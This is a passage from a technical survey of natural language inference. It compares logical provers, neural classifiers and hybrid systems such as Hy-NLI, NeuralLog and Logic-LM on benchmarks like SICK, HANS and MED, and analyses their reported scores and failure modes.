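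GPT-5.5 remained accurate up to depth 16 and declined at depths 20 to 22. Claude Opus 4.7 performed similarly up to depth 12, but its accuracy fell sharply between depths 14 and 16 and was close to chance at 22. Most of the other models declined steeply after depth 10. The problems were well within the models' input limits. These depths are not directly comparable with QMFOL's, where GPT-5.4 had little trouble at depth 20. Newer models have since appeared, so the current limit may be higher.

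Small, independent errors would not cause such a sharp fall. If a model got each step right 98% of the time and guessed whenever a step went wrong, it would score about 89% at depth 12 and still 82% at depth 22. A model that made enough errors to be close to guessing at depth 22 would already do badly at depth 12. One possible explanation is that the number of routes to explore grows with depth. Another is that the models reached the 64,000-token limit set for most replies.

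In some tests, the distribution of labels exaggerates or hides the effect of reasoning depth. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* shows that the share of Unknown answers in unbalanced ProofWriter data falls from 69% at depth 0 to 3% at depth 5. A model that always answered "Unknown" would therefore seem to get much worse with depth, even though it never reasoned.

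Formal mathematics gives related evidence about long proofs. *ProofGap* (2026) breaks written solutions into single steps and tests models on both the steps and the whole exercises. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each filled 87.9% of the single gaps but completed only 21.4% and 13.9% of the exercises, respectively. The 8,192-token limit on replies probably made whole proofs harder. Still, the two models did equally well on single steps but not on whole exercises, so skill at single steps does not fully determine how well a model can construct a long proof.

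## Choosing a logical or a neural system for each sentence pair

Provers rarely give a wrong positive verdict but miss many inferences, while neural classifiers find most inferences but often rely on shortcuts. One way to combine them is to run both and choose which answer to use for each sentence pair. This makes sense only if the two kinds of system have different strengths.

### The argument for dividing the labour

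Lewis and Steedman (2013), in *Combined Distributional and Logical Semantics*, make the argument with the question "Did Google buy YouTube?" and some sentences that might answer it:

- "Google purchased YouTube"
- "Google acquired every company"
- "Google didn't takeover YouTube"

All three require knowing which verbs mean roughly the same as "buy". Too many words have similar meanings to list by hand, but a program can learn which ones do from large amounts of text, because such words occur in similar contexts. Context reveals little about how words like "every" and "didn't" change a sentence's truth, but English has few of these words, so a linguist can write a logical entry for each.

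Lewis and Steedman wrote the entries for function words by hand and used a program to group the other words. In four billion words of news, "write" and "author" tend to link the same pairs of names, such as Shakespeare and Macbeth, so the program gives both words the same symbol, relation37. The prover then needs no axiom to connect them.

Beltagy, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Representing Meaning with a Combination of Logical and Distributional Models*, treat word meaning as a matter of degree. A grumpy person is probably sad, so they write the rule ∀x (grumpy(x) → sad(x)) with a weight that depends on how similar the two word vectors are. In their framework, a situation that obeys a rule of weight w is e^w times as probable as an otherwise equal one that breaks it once. With a weight of 1.5, it is about 4.5 times as probable.

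Kalouli and colleagues apply the same division to whole sentence pairs. They call a pair hard if the inference depends on words like "not", "every", "might" or "fake", and easy otherwise. "Chicago Bulls won the game" and "A basketball game took place" are an easy pair by this definition, although a system needs to know that the Bulls play basketball.

Early evidence supports each half of the argument separately. On 1,000 questions about news, Lewis and Steedman's learned word groups gave 250 answers at 94.1% precision, while WordNet gave 211 at 94.8%. On the quantifier problems in FraCaS, their logic-based system solved 89% of single-premise and 80% of multi-premise problems after they corrected the parser's mistakes. But the FraCaS problems need no word knowledge, and the question test used no theorem proving, so neither test required both abilities. Beltagy and colleagues warn against speculating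 about what either approach could never do, since both keep changing.

### Asking the neural model when the prover finds nothing

The simplest arrangement is a neural fallback. Hu and colleagues accept MonaLog's answer if it is "entailment" or "contradiction", and use BERT's answer if MonaLog returns "neutral". The results on SICK depend on the labels:

| System | Original labels | Corrected labels |
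|---|---|---|
| MonaLog | 77.2% | 81.7% |
| BERT | 86.7% | 85.0% |
| MonaLog, then BERT | 85.4% | 86.0% |

On the original labels, adding MonaLog made BERT worse. About 89% of MonaLog's positive verdicts are right, but BERT does even better on the same pairs. MonaLog gives a positive verdict on roughly 27% of the test set, so an overall loss of 1.4 points means a loss of about 5 points on those pairs, and BERT must have been right on about 94% of them. Falling back on a neural model when a prover finds no answer beats using the neural model alone only if the prover is more accurate on the pairs that the prover can solve, and those pairs tend to be easy for both.

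MonaLog was more useful as a source of training data. Hu and colleagues used it to generate about 42,000 extra pairs, which raised BERT's accuracy on the corrected labels from 85.0% to 86.5%. Running MonaLog before the retrained BERT raised accuracy to 87.2%.

The fallback also has a structural weakness because it ignores every "neutral" from the prover, including correct ones. This matters for the shortcut errors that HANS exposes, in which a model wrongly answers "entailment". Given "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced", a symbolic system may correctly answer "neutral". The fallback then passes the pair to BERT, which is likely to answer "entailment".

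### How Hy-NLI chooses

Hy-NLI, the system of Kalouli and colleagues, has a symbolic engine, a fine-tuned BERT, and a classifier that chooses which of their two labels to use for each sentence pair. Hy-NLI can use the symbolic engine's label even when it is "neutral".

The symbolic engine, GKR4NLI, is a version of natural logic. Given the premise "The dog is eating a bone" and the hypothesis "The dog is not eating a large bone", it works as follows:

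1. It parses each sentence into several graphs. One records who does what to whom, and another records whether the sentence presents each event as real. The eating is real in the premise but not in the hypothesis.
2. It matches words across the sentences with the help of WordNet and a second database of concepts. It marks each premise word as equal to its match, narrower, broader or incompatible. "Dog", "eat" and "bone" are all equal to their matches.
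3. It adjusts the marks for modifiers and quantifiers. "Bone" is broader than "large bone", so eating a bone is broader than eating a large bone.
4. It compares the marks with what each sentence presents as real. The hypothesis denies only the narrower event, which may or may not be happening, so the answer is neutral.

The premise "No man is walking" contradicts the hypothesis "A young man is walking" because every young man is a man. If no rule applies, the engine outputs "neutral".

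Matching words is not enough when they change roles, as in "The dog is chasing the cat" and "The cat is chasing the dog". The team therefore ran a rule-mining program on SICK's training pairs to find combinations of grammatical roles that usually go with one label. They checked the results by hand and kept more than 20 rules. One rule labels a swap of subject and object as a contradiction, which is doubtful for many verbs. "The artist encouraged the secretary" and "The secretary encouraged the artist" can both be true, yet Kalouli and colleagues list the pair as a contradiction. This doesn't lower the system's score on HANS, which merges contradiction with neutral.

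The classifier is a small neural network. Its input does not include the words themselves. It consists of the marks from step 3, whether the matched events are real, unreal or merely possible, and any labels suggested by the mined rules. For each training pair, the target records which component got the answer right:

| Correct component in training | Target | Label that Hy-NLI uses when the classifier predicts this target |
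|---|---|---|
| Symbolic engine only | S | Symbolic engine's |
| BERT only | DL | BERT's |
| Both | B | BERT's |
| Neither | Pair left out | – |

The classifier thus learns which patterns of marks go with a correct symbolic answer and a wrong neural one, rather than learning directly what makes a pair hard. For "A man is running" and "A man is standing still", the symbolic engine outputs "neutral", BERT outputs "contradiction", and the classifier correctly picks BERT.

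The team used the same SICK training pairs to mine the rules, fine-tune BERT and train the classifier. Because BERT had already been trained on these pairs, it probably got more of them right than it would have with new ones. Very few pairs were left that only the symbolic engine got right, so the team had to discard most of the pairs that only BERT got right to balance the two groups.

### The Dasgupta test set

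*Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2018) introduced one of the sets on which Kalouli's team tested Hy-NLI. Its roughly 44,000 pairs all have premises of the form "X is more Y than Z", such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man".

| Type | Contradicted hypothesis | Entailed hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Z is more Y than X | X is more Y than Z |
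| More-less | X is less Y than Z | Z is less Y than X |
| Not | X is not more Y than Z | Z is not more Y than X |

The two hypotheses in each row contain the same words, so a model that ignores word order cannot score above 50%. InferSent, a network that turns each sentence into one vector, processes words in order, but after training on SNLI it scored only 50.4%, 50.4% and 45.2% on the three types.

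InferSent had learned cues from SNLI that fail here. Among the 1,000 SNLI pairs with the most shared words, only 8.5% are contradictions, so InferSent labelled most "same" pairs as entailments. In SNLI, a negation or a pair of opposites such as "more" and "less" usually signals a contradiction.

When Dasgupta's team trained InferSent from scratch on SNLI and 40,000 of their own comparison pairs, it scored over 99% on new comparisons and kept its accuracy on SNLI. When they trained it on SNLI first and the comparisons afterwards, its SNLI accuracy fell from 84.8% to 56.4%. The network could therefore learn the pattern, although the test sentences followed the same templates as the training sentences.

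### What Hy-NLI scored

Kalouli and colleagues did not train on any of the Dasgupta or HANS pairs. The table gives accuracy as a percentage, and the SICK results are for a version of the dataset whose labels the team had partly corrected. The team tried XLNet, another pretrained transformer, in place of BERT.

| System | Average | Dasgupta | HANS | SICK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 61.4 | 50.2 | 47.5 | 86.5 |
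| ccg2lambda | 62.1 | 32.8 | 80.4 | 73.3 |
| MonaLog | 39.5 | 16.0 | 50.0 | 52.5 |
| GKR4NLI (symbolic engine) | 80.3 | 90.8 | 71.7 | 78.5 |
| Hy-NLI with BERT | 81.5 | 90.8 | 68.9 | 84.8 |
| Hy-NLI with XLNet | 69.7 | 72.6 | 53.5 | 83.0 |

The hybrid beats BERT by 20 points on average, but it beats its own symbolic engine by only 1.2. Compared with the engine, it gains 6.3 points on SICK, loses 2.8 on HANS and ties on the comparisons. The average weights each dataset equally, although SICK has only roughly 4,900 test pairs and the others have 70,000 in total. If every pair counted equally, the symbolic engine would be slightly ahead, at about 82.3% against 81.6%.

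Nor does the hybrid beat its better component on any of the three sets. On SICK, the kind of data on which the classifier trained, using BERT for every pair would have been more accurate than choosing. Some of the errors come from the choice itself. For a building "covered by colors" and a "colorful building", the classifier picked the symbolic engine, which could not connect the two phrases. (Chen and colleagues list Hy-NLI at 86.5% on SICK, but that is BERT's score.)

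The XLNet result gives the strongest reason to doubt the classifier. XLNet alone did about as well as BERT, and the symbolic engine was the same, but the hybrid's average fell to 69.7%, well below the engine's own average. The classifier must have sent many more of the difficult pairs to the neural model. Kalouli and colleagues think SICK contains too few combinations of complex phenomena for the classifier to learn from, and expect more varied training data to help.

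The gap between BERT and the symbolic engine also depends on the tests. Kalouli's team chose the Dasgupta set because neural models do poorly on it, and half of HANS is hard for them by design. The team avoided SNLI and MultiNLI because they considered the labels inconsistent, so BERT was trained only on SICK's few thousand pairs. The experiment therefore compares handwritten rules with a neural model that had little training on the same constructions. InferSent's jump to over 99% shows how much such training can matter. GPT-4o later scored 82% on HANS in the test by Min and colleagues, above both Hy-NLI and its symbolic engine.

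Logical systems can also fail at comparisons. Every Dasgupta pair is an entailment or a contradiction, so a system that lacks a rule for "more than" and defaults to "neutral" gets them all wrong. This probably explains much of why MonaLog scored only 16.0% and ccg2lambda 32.8%. A logical system can do well with suitable rules, as Mikami and colleagues found for Japanese comparatives.

### Why MonaLog has two scores on SICK

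MonaLog scores 52.5% on SICK in this comparison and 77.2% in the paper by Hu and colleagues. Kalouli's team ran every system without manual processing before or after inference, whereas Hu's team first rewrote many sentences, for example by turning passives into actives, to help MonaLog match them. The 2018 version of ccg2lambda also scored lower in this comparison, at 73.3% compared with a published 84.3%.

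Missed matches can't explain the whole drop, though, because a system that finds no proofs and always answers "neutral" would score 56.8% here. MonaLog scored 52.5%, so it must have wrongly labelled more neutral pairs as entailment or contradiction than it correctly labelled entailments and contradictions. The different labels don't explain the drop either, since corrected labels helped MonaLog in Hu's own tests. Something else probably went wrong when Kalouli's team ran the system on the raw sentences, so their result is a poor guide to what MonaLog can do. They do not analyse its errors.

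### When the choice is easy

Researchers still build systems that choose a component in advance, and some choose among several provers, as *SymbolLKG* (2026) does. *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen, 2026) describes such a system for a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Its router sends arithmetic, algebra and logic questions to exact solvers, and only word problems to a small language model. It got 78.0% of 100 test questions right, compared with 58.7% when the same language model had the same solvers and chose when to use them. When the model had more room to write out its reasoning, the router's score rose to 98.3%.

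The router chose the right category every time, but so did an earlier version with handwritten patterns. An arithmetic expression, a list of rules about Felix the cat and a word problem look different from one another, whereas hard and easy inference pairs often look alike and may differ only by a "not" or a swapped subject. Perfect routing on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a classifier could choose the right system for each sentence pair.

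### Pairs that need both components

A system that only chooses between the logical and neural answers fails whenever both are wrong. This is likely when a pair needs both learned word knowledge and logic, as the pair containing "Google didn't takeover YouTube" does. Kalouli and colleagues say that current test sets contain no such pairs. That is a little too strong, because the SICK pair about weights and barbells needs a fact about words as well as negation, although LangPro solved it using WordNet.

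A symbolic system would have more trouble with "Nobody is holding tools used for fishing" and "A man is holding fishing poles", which contradict each other. A prover may have no entry that links "fishing poles" to "tools used for fishing". If a neural classifier also mishandles "nobody", choosing between the two systems doesn't help.

Kalouli and colleagues suggest using word vectors in the symbolic engine's matching step, which would let it connect such phrases before applying its rules. Chen and colleagues make a related criticism, that Hy-NLI's two sides reach their decisions separately. They built NeuralLog so that logical and neural steps could contribute to the same inference.

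## Proof search with learned components

A prover fails when it lacks a fact, cannot match a rewording, or runs out of time, and learning can help with all three. A program can extract missing facts from labelled sentence pairs, one neural network can judge whether two phrases mean the same, and another can suggest which premises a proof needs. Some researchers have instead started with a neural network and trained it to reach its label through natural-logic steps. These designs differ most in the effect of the learned part's mistakes, since a wrong fact can cause a wrong verdict, while a wrong suggestion about where to search only slows the search.

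### Working out facts from the right answer

LangPro normally uses facts about words to infer a label. In *Learning as Abduction*, Abzianidze reversed this, so that the prover starts from the label of a training pair and searches for facts that would have let it find the proof. Reasoning from an observation to its best explanation is called abduction.

Suppose the premise is "A boy is cradling a hedgehog", the hypothesis is "A young person is holding a small animal", and the label is entailment. LangPro assumes that the premise is true and the hypothesis false. It knows that boys are people, that hedgehogs are animals and that cradling is a kind of holding, so most branches of its proof end in contradiction. Two stay open:

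- In one, the boy is not young. The fact that "boy" entails "young" would close this branch, and so would the fact that "boy" entails "young person".
- In the other, the hedgehog is not small. Here "hedgehog" would have to entail "small" or "small animal".

Either fact or both would close a branch, which gives three options per branch and nine for the whole proof. LangPro narrows them down with several filters:

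1. It keeps only relations between short phrases of the same word class, which removes "boy" entails "young".
2. It rejects facts that conflict with WordNet or with the sentences themselves. A sentence about baby pandas, for example, rules out the idea that "baby" and "panda" exclude each other.
3. It prefers sets with no superfluous facts.
4. It rejects any set that does not solve more training pairs than it breaks.
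5. If several sets remain, it takes the one with the fewest words.

For the hedgehog pair, these filters would leave "boy" entails "young person" and "hedgehog" entails "small animal". The program would learn neither, because neither closes every open branch on its own. Abzianidze accepted only facts that do, since finding the best set of facts is too slow in general. The program therefore learns when a single missing fact blocks a proof, such as that putting make-up on excludes removing it.

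LangPro learned 312 relations from 5,000 SICK training pairs. Abzianidze judged them out of context and found only 26.6% correct. Another 28.9% were reversed, such as "look at" entailing "stare at", and 15.7% held only in some contexts, such as "in the dark" entailing "at night". The remaining 28.8% were simply wrong. Some of these errors came from the preference for short explanations. Because looking toward the stars entails looking toward the sky, LangPro learned that "star" entails "sky". Others came from SICK's labels, and from one of them it learned that every dog is a bulldog.

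These relations did less damage than one might expect, probably because a wrong fact matters only when both of its words appear in the same test problem. They did not replace WordNet, without which cross-validation accuracy on the training data fell by 2.4 points.

### Turning unproved goals into phrase axioms

Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2018), in *Acquisition of Phrase Correspondences using Natural Deduction Proofs*, had earlier taught ccg2lambda whole phrases. That system already added WordNet facts when a proof stalled, but it compared one word with one word, which fails on this pair:

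- Premise: "A lady is cutting up some meat precisely"
- Hypothesis: "Some meat is being cut into pieces by a woman"

The learning procedure works like this:

1. The prover matches the meat and the cutting in the two sentences, and uses WordNet to get from "lady" to "woman".
2. Two goals remain, piece(x) and into(y, x), where y is the cutting and x is whatever the meat is cut into. Nothing in the premise corresponds to x.
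3. The system gathers the unproved goals connected to x, but does not follow links to a verb's subject or object, so it stays within one phrase.
4. It collects what the premise states about the same event y, which is cut(y), up(y) and precisely(y).
5. It joins the two groups into an axiom:

∀y (cut(y) ∧ up(y) ∧ precisely(y) → ∃x (into(y, x) ∧ piece(x)))

The axiom is sensible but narrower than necessary, since cutting something up produces pieces whether or not the cutting is precise. Other axioms are too broad. In one training pair, the premise has a man on a sport bike doing a wheelie and the hypothesis has a biker doing one. From this the system learned ∀x (man(x) → biker(x)), dropping the condition about the bike. From another pair, about a child on a trampoline, it learned that all jumping happens in the air. With these two axioms it proved that "A man is jumping into an empty pool"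 contradicts "There is no biker jumping in the air", though SICK labels the pair neutral.

Yanaka and colleagues extracted 9,445 axioms from the training pairs labelled entailment or contradiction, and kept them all. The number is not directly comparable with LangPro's 312 relations, because their system splits a phrase into several smaller axioms. Still, LangPro filtered its facts and ccg2lambda did not, and the difference shows in the scores on the SICK test set:

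| System | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangPro with WordNet | 97.6% | 62.2% | 83.0% |
| LangPro with WordNet and learned relations | 94.3% | 67.9% | 84.4% |
| ccg2lambda with word databases | 97.1% | 63.6% | 83.1% |
| ccg2lambda with learned phrases only | 85.6% | 72.1% | 83.0% |
| ccg2lambda with both | 84.2% | 77.3% | 84.3% |

The test set has about 2,150 entailments and contradictions, so each prover's gains can be estimated. Learning gave LangPro about 120 more right verdicts and 55 more wrong ones, so about seven in ten of the new verdicts were right. The phrase axioms gave ccg2lambda about 290 more right verdicts and 270 more wrong ones, so only slightly more than half were right. Both provers gained only a little over one point of accuracy, because each false proof about a neutral pair offsets a newly found inference.

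A system that learns from pairs can also miss relations involving words that the pairs don't contain. The word "explorer" never appeared in ccg2lambda's training pairs, so the system could not infer from a group of explorers walking through the grass that some people were walking.

### Facts with weights

LangPro and ccg2lambda treat a fact as certain once they have accepted it. Beltagy and colleagues let a fact be only probable, and they use this pair to show how:

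- Premise: "A grumpy ogre is not smiling"
- Hypothesis: "A monster with a bad temper is not laughing"

The inference needs three rules from different sources. WordNet supplies the rule that "ogre" entails "monster", which the system treats as certain. A large paraphrase database supplies the rule that "laugh" entails "smile", with a weight. The rule runs in this direction because both verbs are negated, and if the ogre is not smiling, it is not laughing. No database links "grumpy" to "with a bad temper", so the system finds this rule by aligning the two sentences and seeing what is left unmatched. A trained classifier then gives the rule a weight.

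A Markov Logic Network combines the rules. It considers every possible situation involving the things in the sentences and gives each a probability:

P(situation) = (1/Z) · exp(w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …)

Here wᵢ is the weight of rule i, nᵢ is the number of cases in which the situation obeys it, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the rule about grumpiness has a weight of 1.5 and nothing else affects the ogre's temper, the ogre is about 4.5 times as likely to have a bad temper as not, a probability of about 82%.

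The system calculates the probability of the hypothesis and, separately, that of its negation. The label is entailment if the first is high and the second low, contradiction if the reverse is true, and neutral if the two are similar. A small classifier learns the boundaries between these cases.

Computing probabilities this way can produce wrong inferences. The network includes only things named in the problem. If the premise mentions one ogre, Shrek, and says that he is green, then every ogre in the network is green, and "All ogres are green" would wrongly follow. Beltagy and colleagues therefore add another ogre about which nothing else is known and check whether it must be green too. The system also treats most statements as false by default, which would make "is not laughing" true without any evidence. To prevent this, it adds weak evidence that the ogre is laughing, which the premise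 then has to outweigh.

To build and test the classifier, the team collected and labelled 10,213 distinct word and phrase rules that the system generated for SICK. Only 3,106 were true entailments, so a system that accepted every rule suggested by aligning two sentences would be wrong about most of them. Chen and colleagues list the full system at 85.1% on SICK, slightly above the two provers with learned facts. This is weak evidence that the weights help, because the system also uses handwritten rules, several databases and a trained classifier for the final label.

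### NeuralLog: a path from premise to hypothesis

In NeuralLog, Chen and colleagues use a neural network during the proof instead of before it. They treat inference as a search for a path from the premise to the hypothesis, where each step is an edit that should keep the sentence true.

The system begins by parsing the premise and marking the polarity of each word, as MonaLog does. It can then make three kinds of edit:

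- **Lexical:** it replaces a word with a synonym, or with a more general or more specific word if the polarity mark allows it. The words come from WordNet and ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and NeuralLog only tries those that occur in the hypothesis.
- **Phrasal:** it deletes a modifier, or inserts one from the hypothesis, again as the mark allows.
- **Syntactic variation:** it replaces a phrase with a paraphrase from the hypothesis. This is the neural step.

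For the neural step, NeuralLog splits both sentences into phrases and compares every phrase in one with every phrase in the other. ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT already fine-tuned on paraphrases from news text, estimates the probability that two phrases mean the same thing. NeuralLog accepts a pair if the probability is above 0.85. "Tall man" and "man who is tall" score 0.98, while "tall man" and "running along a roadway" score 0.03.

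Trying every edit in every order would take too long, so a controller compares the grammatical structure of the two sentences and recommends which kinds of edit to try. A beam search then keeps only the most promising sentences at each step. Another neural model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a vector, and the sentences whose vectors are closest to the hypothesis's vector rank highest.

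In one example, the premise describes a motorcyclist with a red helmet who is riding a blue motorcycle down the road. The hypothesis is "A motorcyclist is riding a motorbike along a roadway", and the path between them has four edits:

| Edit | Kind | Sentence after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "with a red helmet" | Phrasal | A motorcyclist is riding a blue motorcycle down the road |
| Delete "blue" | Phrasal | A motorcyclist is riding a motorcycle down the road |
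| "motorcycle" → "motorbike" | Lexical | A motorcyclist is riding a motorbike down the road |
| "down the road" → "along a roadway" | Syntactic variation | A motorcyclist is riding a motorbike along a roadway |

If the search reaches the hypothesis, the label is entailment. Otherwise, the controller looks for signs of contradiction, such as "some" becoming "no", a verb gaining a negation, or the subject and object changing places. It then checks whether another difference cancels the conflict. For example, "A person is eating" and "No tall person is eating" conflict in "a" and "no", but "tall" makes the pair neutral because the person eating may be short. If no contradiction remains, the label is neutral.

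Paraphrase steps let NeuralLog continue a proof past a phrase such as "tools used for fishing", and the rules for "no" and "every" still apply to the result. But unlike polarity steps, paraphrase steps don't guarantee a valid inference. A pair that scores 0.86 counts as a full match, and one bad match in the proof makes the verdict unreliable. Paraphrase steps also ignore the direction of entailment. Fishing poles are tools used for fishing, but so are nets, so NeuralLog could wrongly infer "Nobody is holding tools used for fishing" from "Nobody is holding fishing poles".

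### What NeuralLog scored

| System | SICK accuracy |
|---|---|
| NeuralLog | 90.3% |
| NeuralLog without the paraphrase model | 71.4% |
| NeuralLog without the monotonicity rules | 74.7% |
| BERT, fine-tuned on SICK | 86.7% |
| LangPro with learned relations | 84.4% |

NeuralLog is the first system in this comparison to combine the two approaches and clearly beat both. Its accuracy drops when either the logical or the neural part is removed, so it needs both. Chen and colleagues conclude from these drops that the two parts contribute about equally, but the drops do not measure what either approach can do alone. MonaLog, which uses monotonicity rules and no neural network, scores 77.2%, more than either reduced version of NeuralLog.

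NeuralLog's published precision of 88.0% cannot be compared directly with LangPro's 94.3%, which covers only entailment and contradiction. NeuralLog's figure must be an average over all three labels, because the precision and recall published for its reduced versions would otherwise be inconsistent with their low accuracies.

NeuralLog's 90.3% also needs some caution. Kalouli and colleagues' strict-logic labels differ from the original labels on 1,064 of SICK's 9,927 pairs, so a perfectly logical system would score only about 89% on the originals. NeuralLog's higher score suggests that some of its rules fit the habits of SICK's annotators in addition to logic.

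On MED, the monotonicity test, NeuralLog scored 91.4% on upward pairs, 93.9% on downward pairs and 93.4% overall. BERT with extra monotonicity training reached 71.6%. A rule-based system would be expected to win on MED, since many of its pairs were labeled using polarity rules. The result shows that the paraphrase model and the search do not stop the rules from working, which was a risk.

Most of NeuralLog's missed entailments on SICK come from familiar problems, such as parsing errors and missing world knowledge. In one pair, the parser split "A black, red, white and pink dress is being worn by a woman" into two trees. In another, the system did not infer that a man doing a bicycle trick is a cyclist.

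### A network that tells the prover where to look

Vargas Guzmán and colleagues fine-tuned their language models on syllogisms to help a prover, and tested the combination. The prover uses no learning and works backwards from the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is not among the premises, the prover guesses statements that would imply it, then tries to derive each of those in the same way. With n nouns, there are up to n(n − 1) statements of the form "All a are b" to try at each step, so 11 nouns give up to 110 candidates for one step and 12,100 combinations for two. If this direct search fails, the prover assumes that the hypothesis is false and looks for a contradiction among all the statements it could form.

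The hybrid version works as follows:

1. One network proposes premises for the proof, and another proposes a statement that should lead to a contradiction.
2. The prover searches using only the proposed premises, and tries the proposed contradiction first.
3. If it finds no proof, it starts again with all the premises.

The prover still checks every step, so the networks cannot make it accept a false conclusion, provided that the program discards any premise that a network invented. The networks also cannot make the prover miss a proof, because step 3 is the full search. Vargas Guzmán and colleagues therefore describe the hybrid as sound and complete however badly the networks perform.

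They counted steps on about 2,000 valid hypotheses, where a step is one call to the prover's main search function. The averages are geometric means:

| Prover | Steps per proof |
|---|---|
| No network | 10^5.7 (about 500,000) |
| With networks trained on all chain lengths | 10^2.4 (about 250) |
| With GPT-4o-mini trained without short chains | 10^2.7 (about 500) |
| With T5 trained without short chains | 10^3.1 (about 1,300) |

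The networks cut the search by a factor of about 2,000. Even those that had done badly on unfamiliar short chains eliminated more than 99% of the steps, so this design works even with networks that are unreliable on their own.

The networks do reduce the number of search steps, but this is weaker evidence of practical speed because the count leaves out the computation inside the networks, which is large compared with a simple search step. The unaided prover is also deliberately basic. Checking whether a chain of "all" statements connects two nouns amounts to finding a path in a graph, and an ordinary graph search does this by looking at each premise at most once, which takes a few dozen steps for about 40 premises. A network would be more useful for richer logics that have no such shortcut, and Vargas Guzmán and colleagues plan to try the design on some of them.

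The test also covered only hypotheses that have a proof. When no proof exists, as with the neutral pairs that make up more than half of SICK, the prover has to finish the full search, and the network's guidance does not shorten it. Slow search is also seldom the main problem on text like this. Most of LangPro's failed proofs lacked a fact or a correct parse, which better guidance cannot supply.

### Networks that answer through natural-logic steps

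The remaining design starts from a neural network and makes it work like a natural-logic system. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-symbolic Natural Logic with Introspective Revision for Natural Language Inference*, built theirs on GPT-2, an early language model. It divides the hypothesis into phrases and works through them from left to right:

1. For each phrase, the network predicts how it relates to the matching part of the premise. It chooses among five relations, because the researchers merged negation with alternation and left out cover, which is rare.
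2. A rule-based tool adjusts the relation for its context, such as a preceding "not".
3. A fixed table joins the result with the relation found so far.
4. The relation after the last phrase determines the label.

In one example, the premise places a biker next to a fountain, and the hypothesis places one next to the ocean. The network predicts forward entailment for "A biker rides", equivalence for "next to" and alternation for "the ocean". Joining these relations gives alternation, so the label is contradiction.

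SNLI supplies only the final labels, not the relations the network should predict. Feng and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a sequence of relations and gets a reward if they lead to the correct label. If the label is wrong, the last phrase gets a penalty of 1, and the penalty halves with each phrase before it.

This reward does not distinguish a correct path from one that reaches the right label by chance. Three phrases with five possible relations each give 125 sequences. If every phrase is in an upward position, 12 of these sequences end in contradiction, and all 12 earn the same reward. One of them assigns alternation to "A biker rides" and equivalence to the other two phrases, although a biker riding does not conflict with anything in the premise.

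Training includes a revision step to steer the network away from such paths. After the network samples a sequence, the program tries up to three other relations for the phrases, drawn from WordNet and some simple rules. It normally keeps a change that leads to the right label. If the label is still wrong, the program looks for a single change that would fix it. By the end of training, revised sequences reached the right label 98.4% of the time.

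The table compares this network with BERT. Both were trained only on SNLI for the first three rows. For the rest, they were trained on a small set of generated sentences, following the held-out design that Yanaka's team had used to test systematicity.

| Test | BERT | Network with natural-logic steps |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.1% | 87.5% |
| MED | 45.9% | 66.7% |
| MoNLI | 53.0% | 87.8% |
| Unseen combinations of quantifier and edit | 69.2% | 95.1% |
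| The same, with an adverb at the start | 50.8% | 61.0% |
| The same, with a short phrase at the start | 49.3% | 61.5% |

The network loses a little accuracy on ordinary pairs and gains a lot on monotonicity. Much of the gain comes from the fixed parts. The tool in step 2 has a built-in rule that "no" reverses the direction of inference, so the network does not have to learn it. Giving BERT the same polarity information as extra input did not help it (65.4% on the unseen combinations), which suggests that the fixed procedure for using the polarity marks matters more than the marks. But adding an adverb at the start of the sentence, which does not affect the inference, still lowered the network's accuracy by 34 points. The neural step, which judges how two phrases relate, is as sensitive to unfamiliar sentence structures as BERT was.

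*Neural Fuzzy Logic Reasoning for Natural Language Inference* (Wu, 2022) describes a related system that predicts entailment, contradiction or neutral for each pair of matching phrases, then combines these labels with fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true. Because the degrees of truth change smoothly, ordinary training on sentence labels can also adjust the phrase labels. Given "Several men helping each other pull in a fishing net" and "There is one man holding the net", the system should find that "several men" contradicts "one man", and therefore that the sentences contradict each other. The rule is that one contradictory pair of phrases makes the sentences contradictory. This works here, but not for "Someone was early" and "Someone was late", which can both be true.

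### What the visible steps prove

Both networks compute the label from their intermediate steps, so a reader can follow the joins from the predicted relations to the answer, which is impossible with BERT's scores. With a chain of thought, a model can still give an answer that does not follow from the reasoning it wrote.

The steps of a proof can join validly to give the label even when they don't each reflect a judgement about their own phrase. Feng and colleagues showed this by replacing GPT-2 with BERT. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its prediction for "A biker rides" cannot depend on "the ocean", which comes later. BERT processes the whole pair at once. In 82% of the cases that people examined, the BERT version reached its final label at the first phrase and then assigned relations that would leave it unchanged, such as a series of equivalences.

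Three graduate students looked at the phrases that had determined the label in 100 SNLI pairs. They judged the phrases a plausible reason for the right label in 80 cases for the left-to-right version and 29 for the BERT version. This tested only whether the phrases made sense to a reader, not whether the relations were correct. On a set of two-step problems where the right intermediate relations are known, the network's intermediate results were right 52% of the time and its final labels 62% of the time. Part of the gap arises because several relations share one label, so a wrong relation can still give the right label.

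## Language models as translators for a theorem prover

Systems that build formulas from a parse need handwritten templates, and a wrong parse or a missing template usually prevents a proof. A language model can write the formulas instead, a step researchers call autoformalization. The model handles loose phrasing, and a few worked examples in the prompt are enough to teach it the format. A theorem prover then checks whether the conclusion follows.

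The theorem prover searches for the proof, so the language model avoids the step where long chains of thought tend to go wrong. The weak point is the translation, because a grammar or template no longer determines how sentences become formulas.

### Three systems from 2023

Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, describe a pipeline with four steps:

1. The model names the predicates it will use and writes a formula for each sentence.
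2. A solver that suits the type of problem works out the answer. First-order problems go to Prover9, chains of simple rules to Pyke, ordering puzzles to a constraint solver, and questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT) to Z3, which checks whether a set of constraints can all hold at once.
3. If the solver returns an error message, the model receives the message, its faulty formula and some examples of common mistakes, and tries again.
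4. If the formulas still don't run, the model answers by chain of thought.

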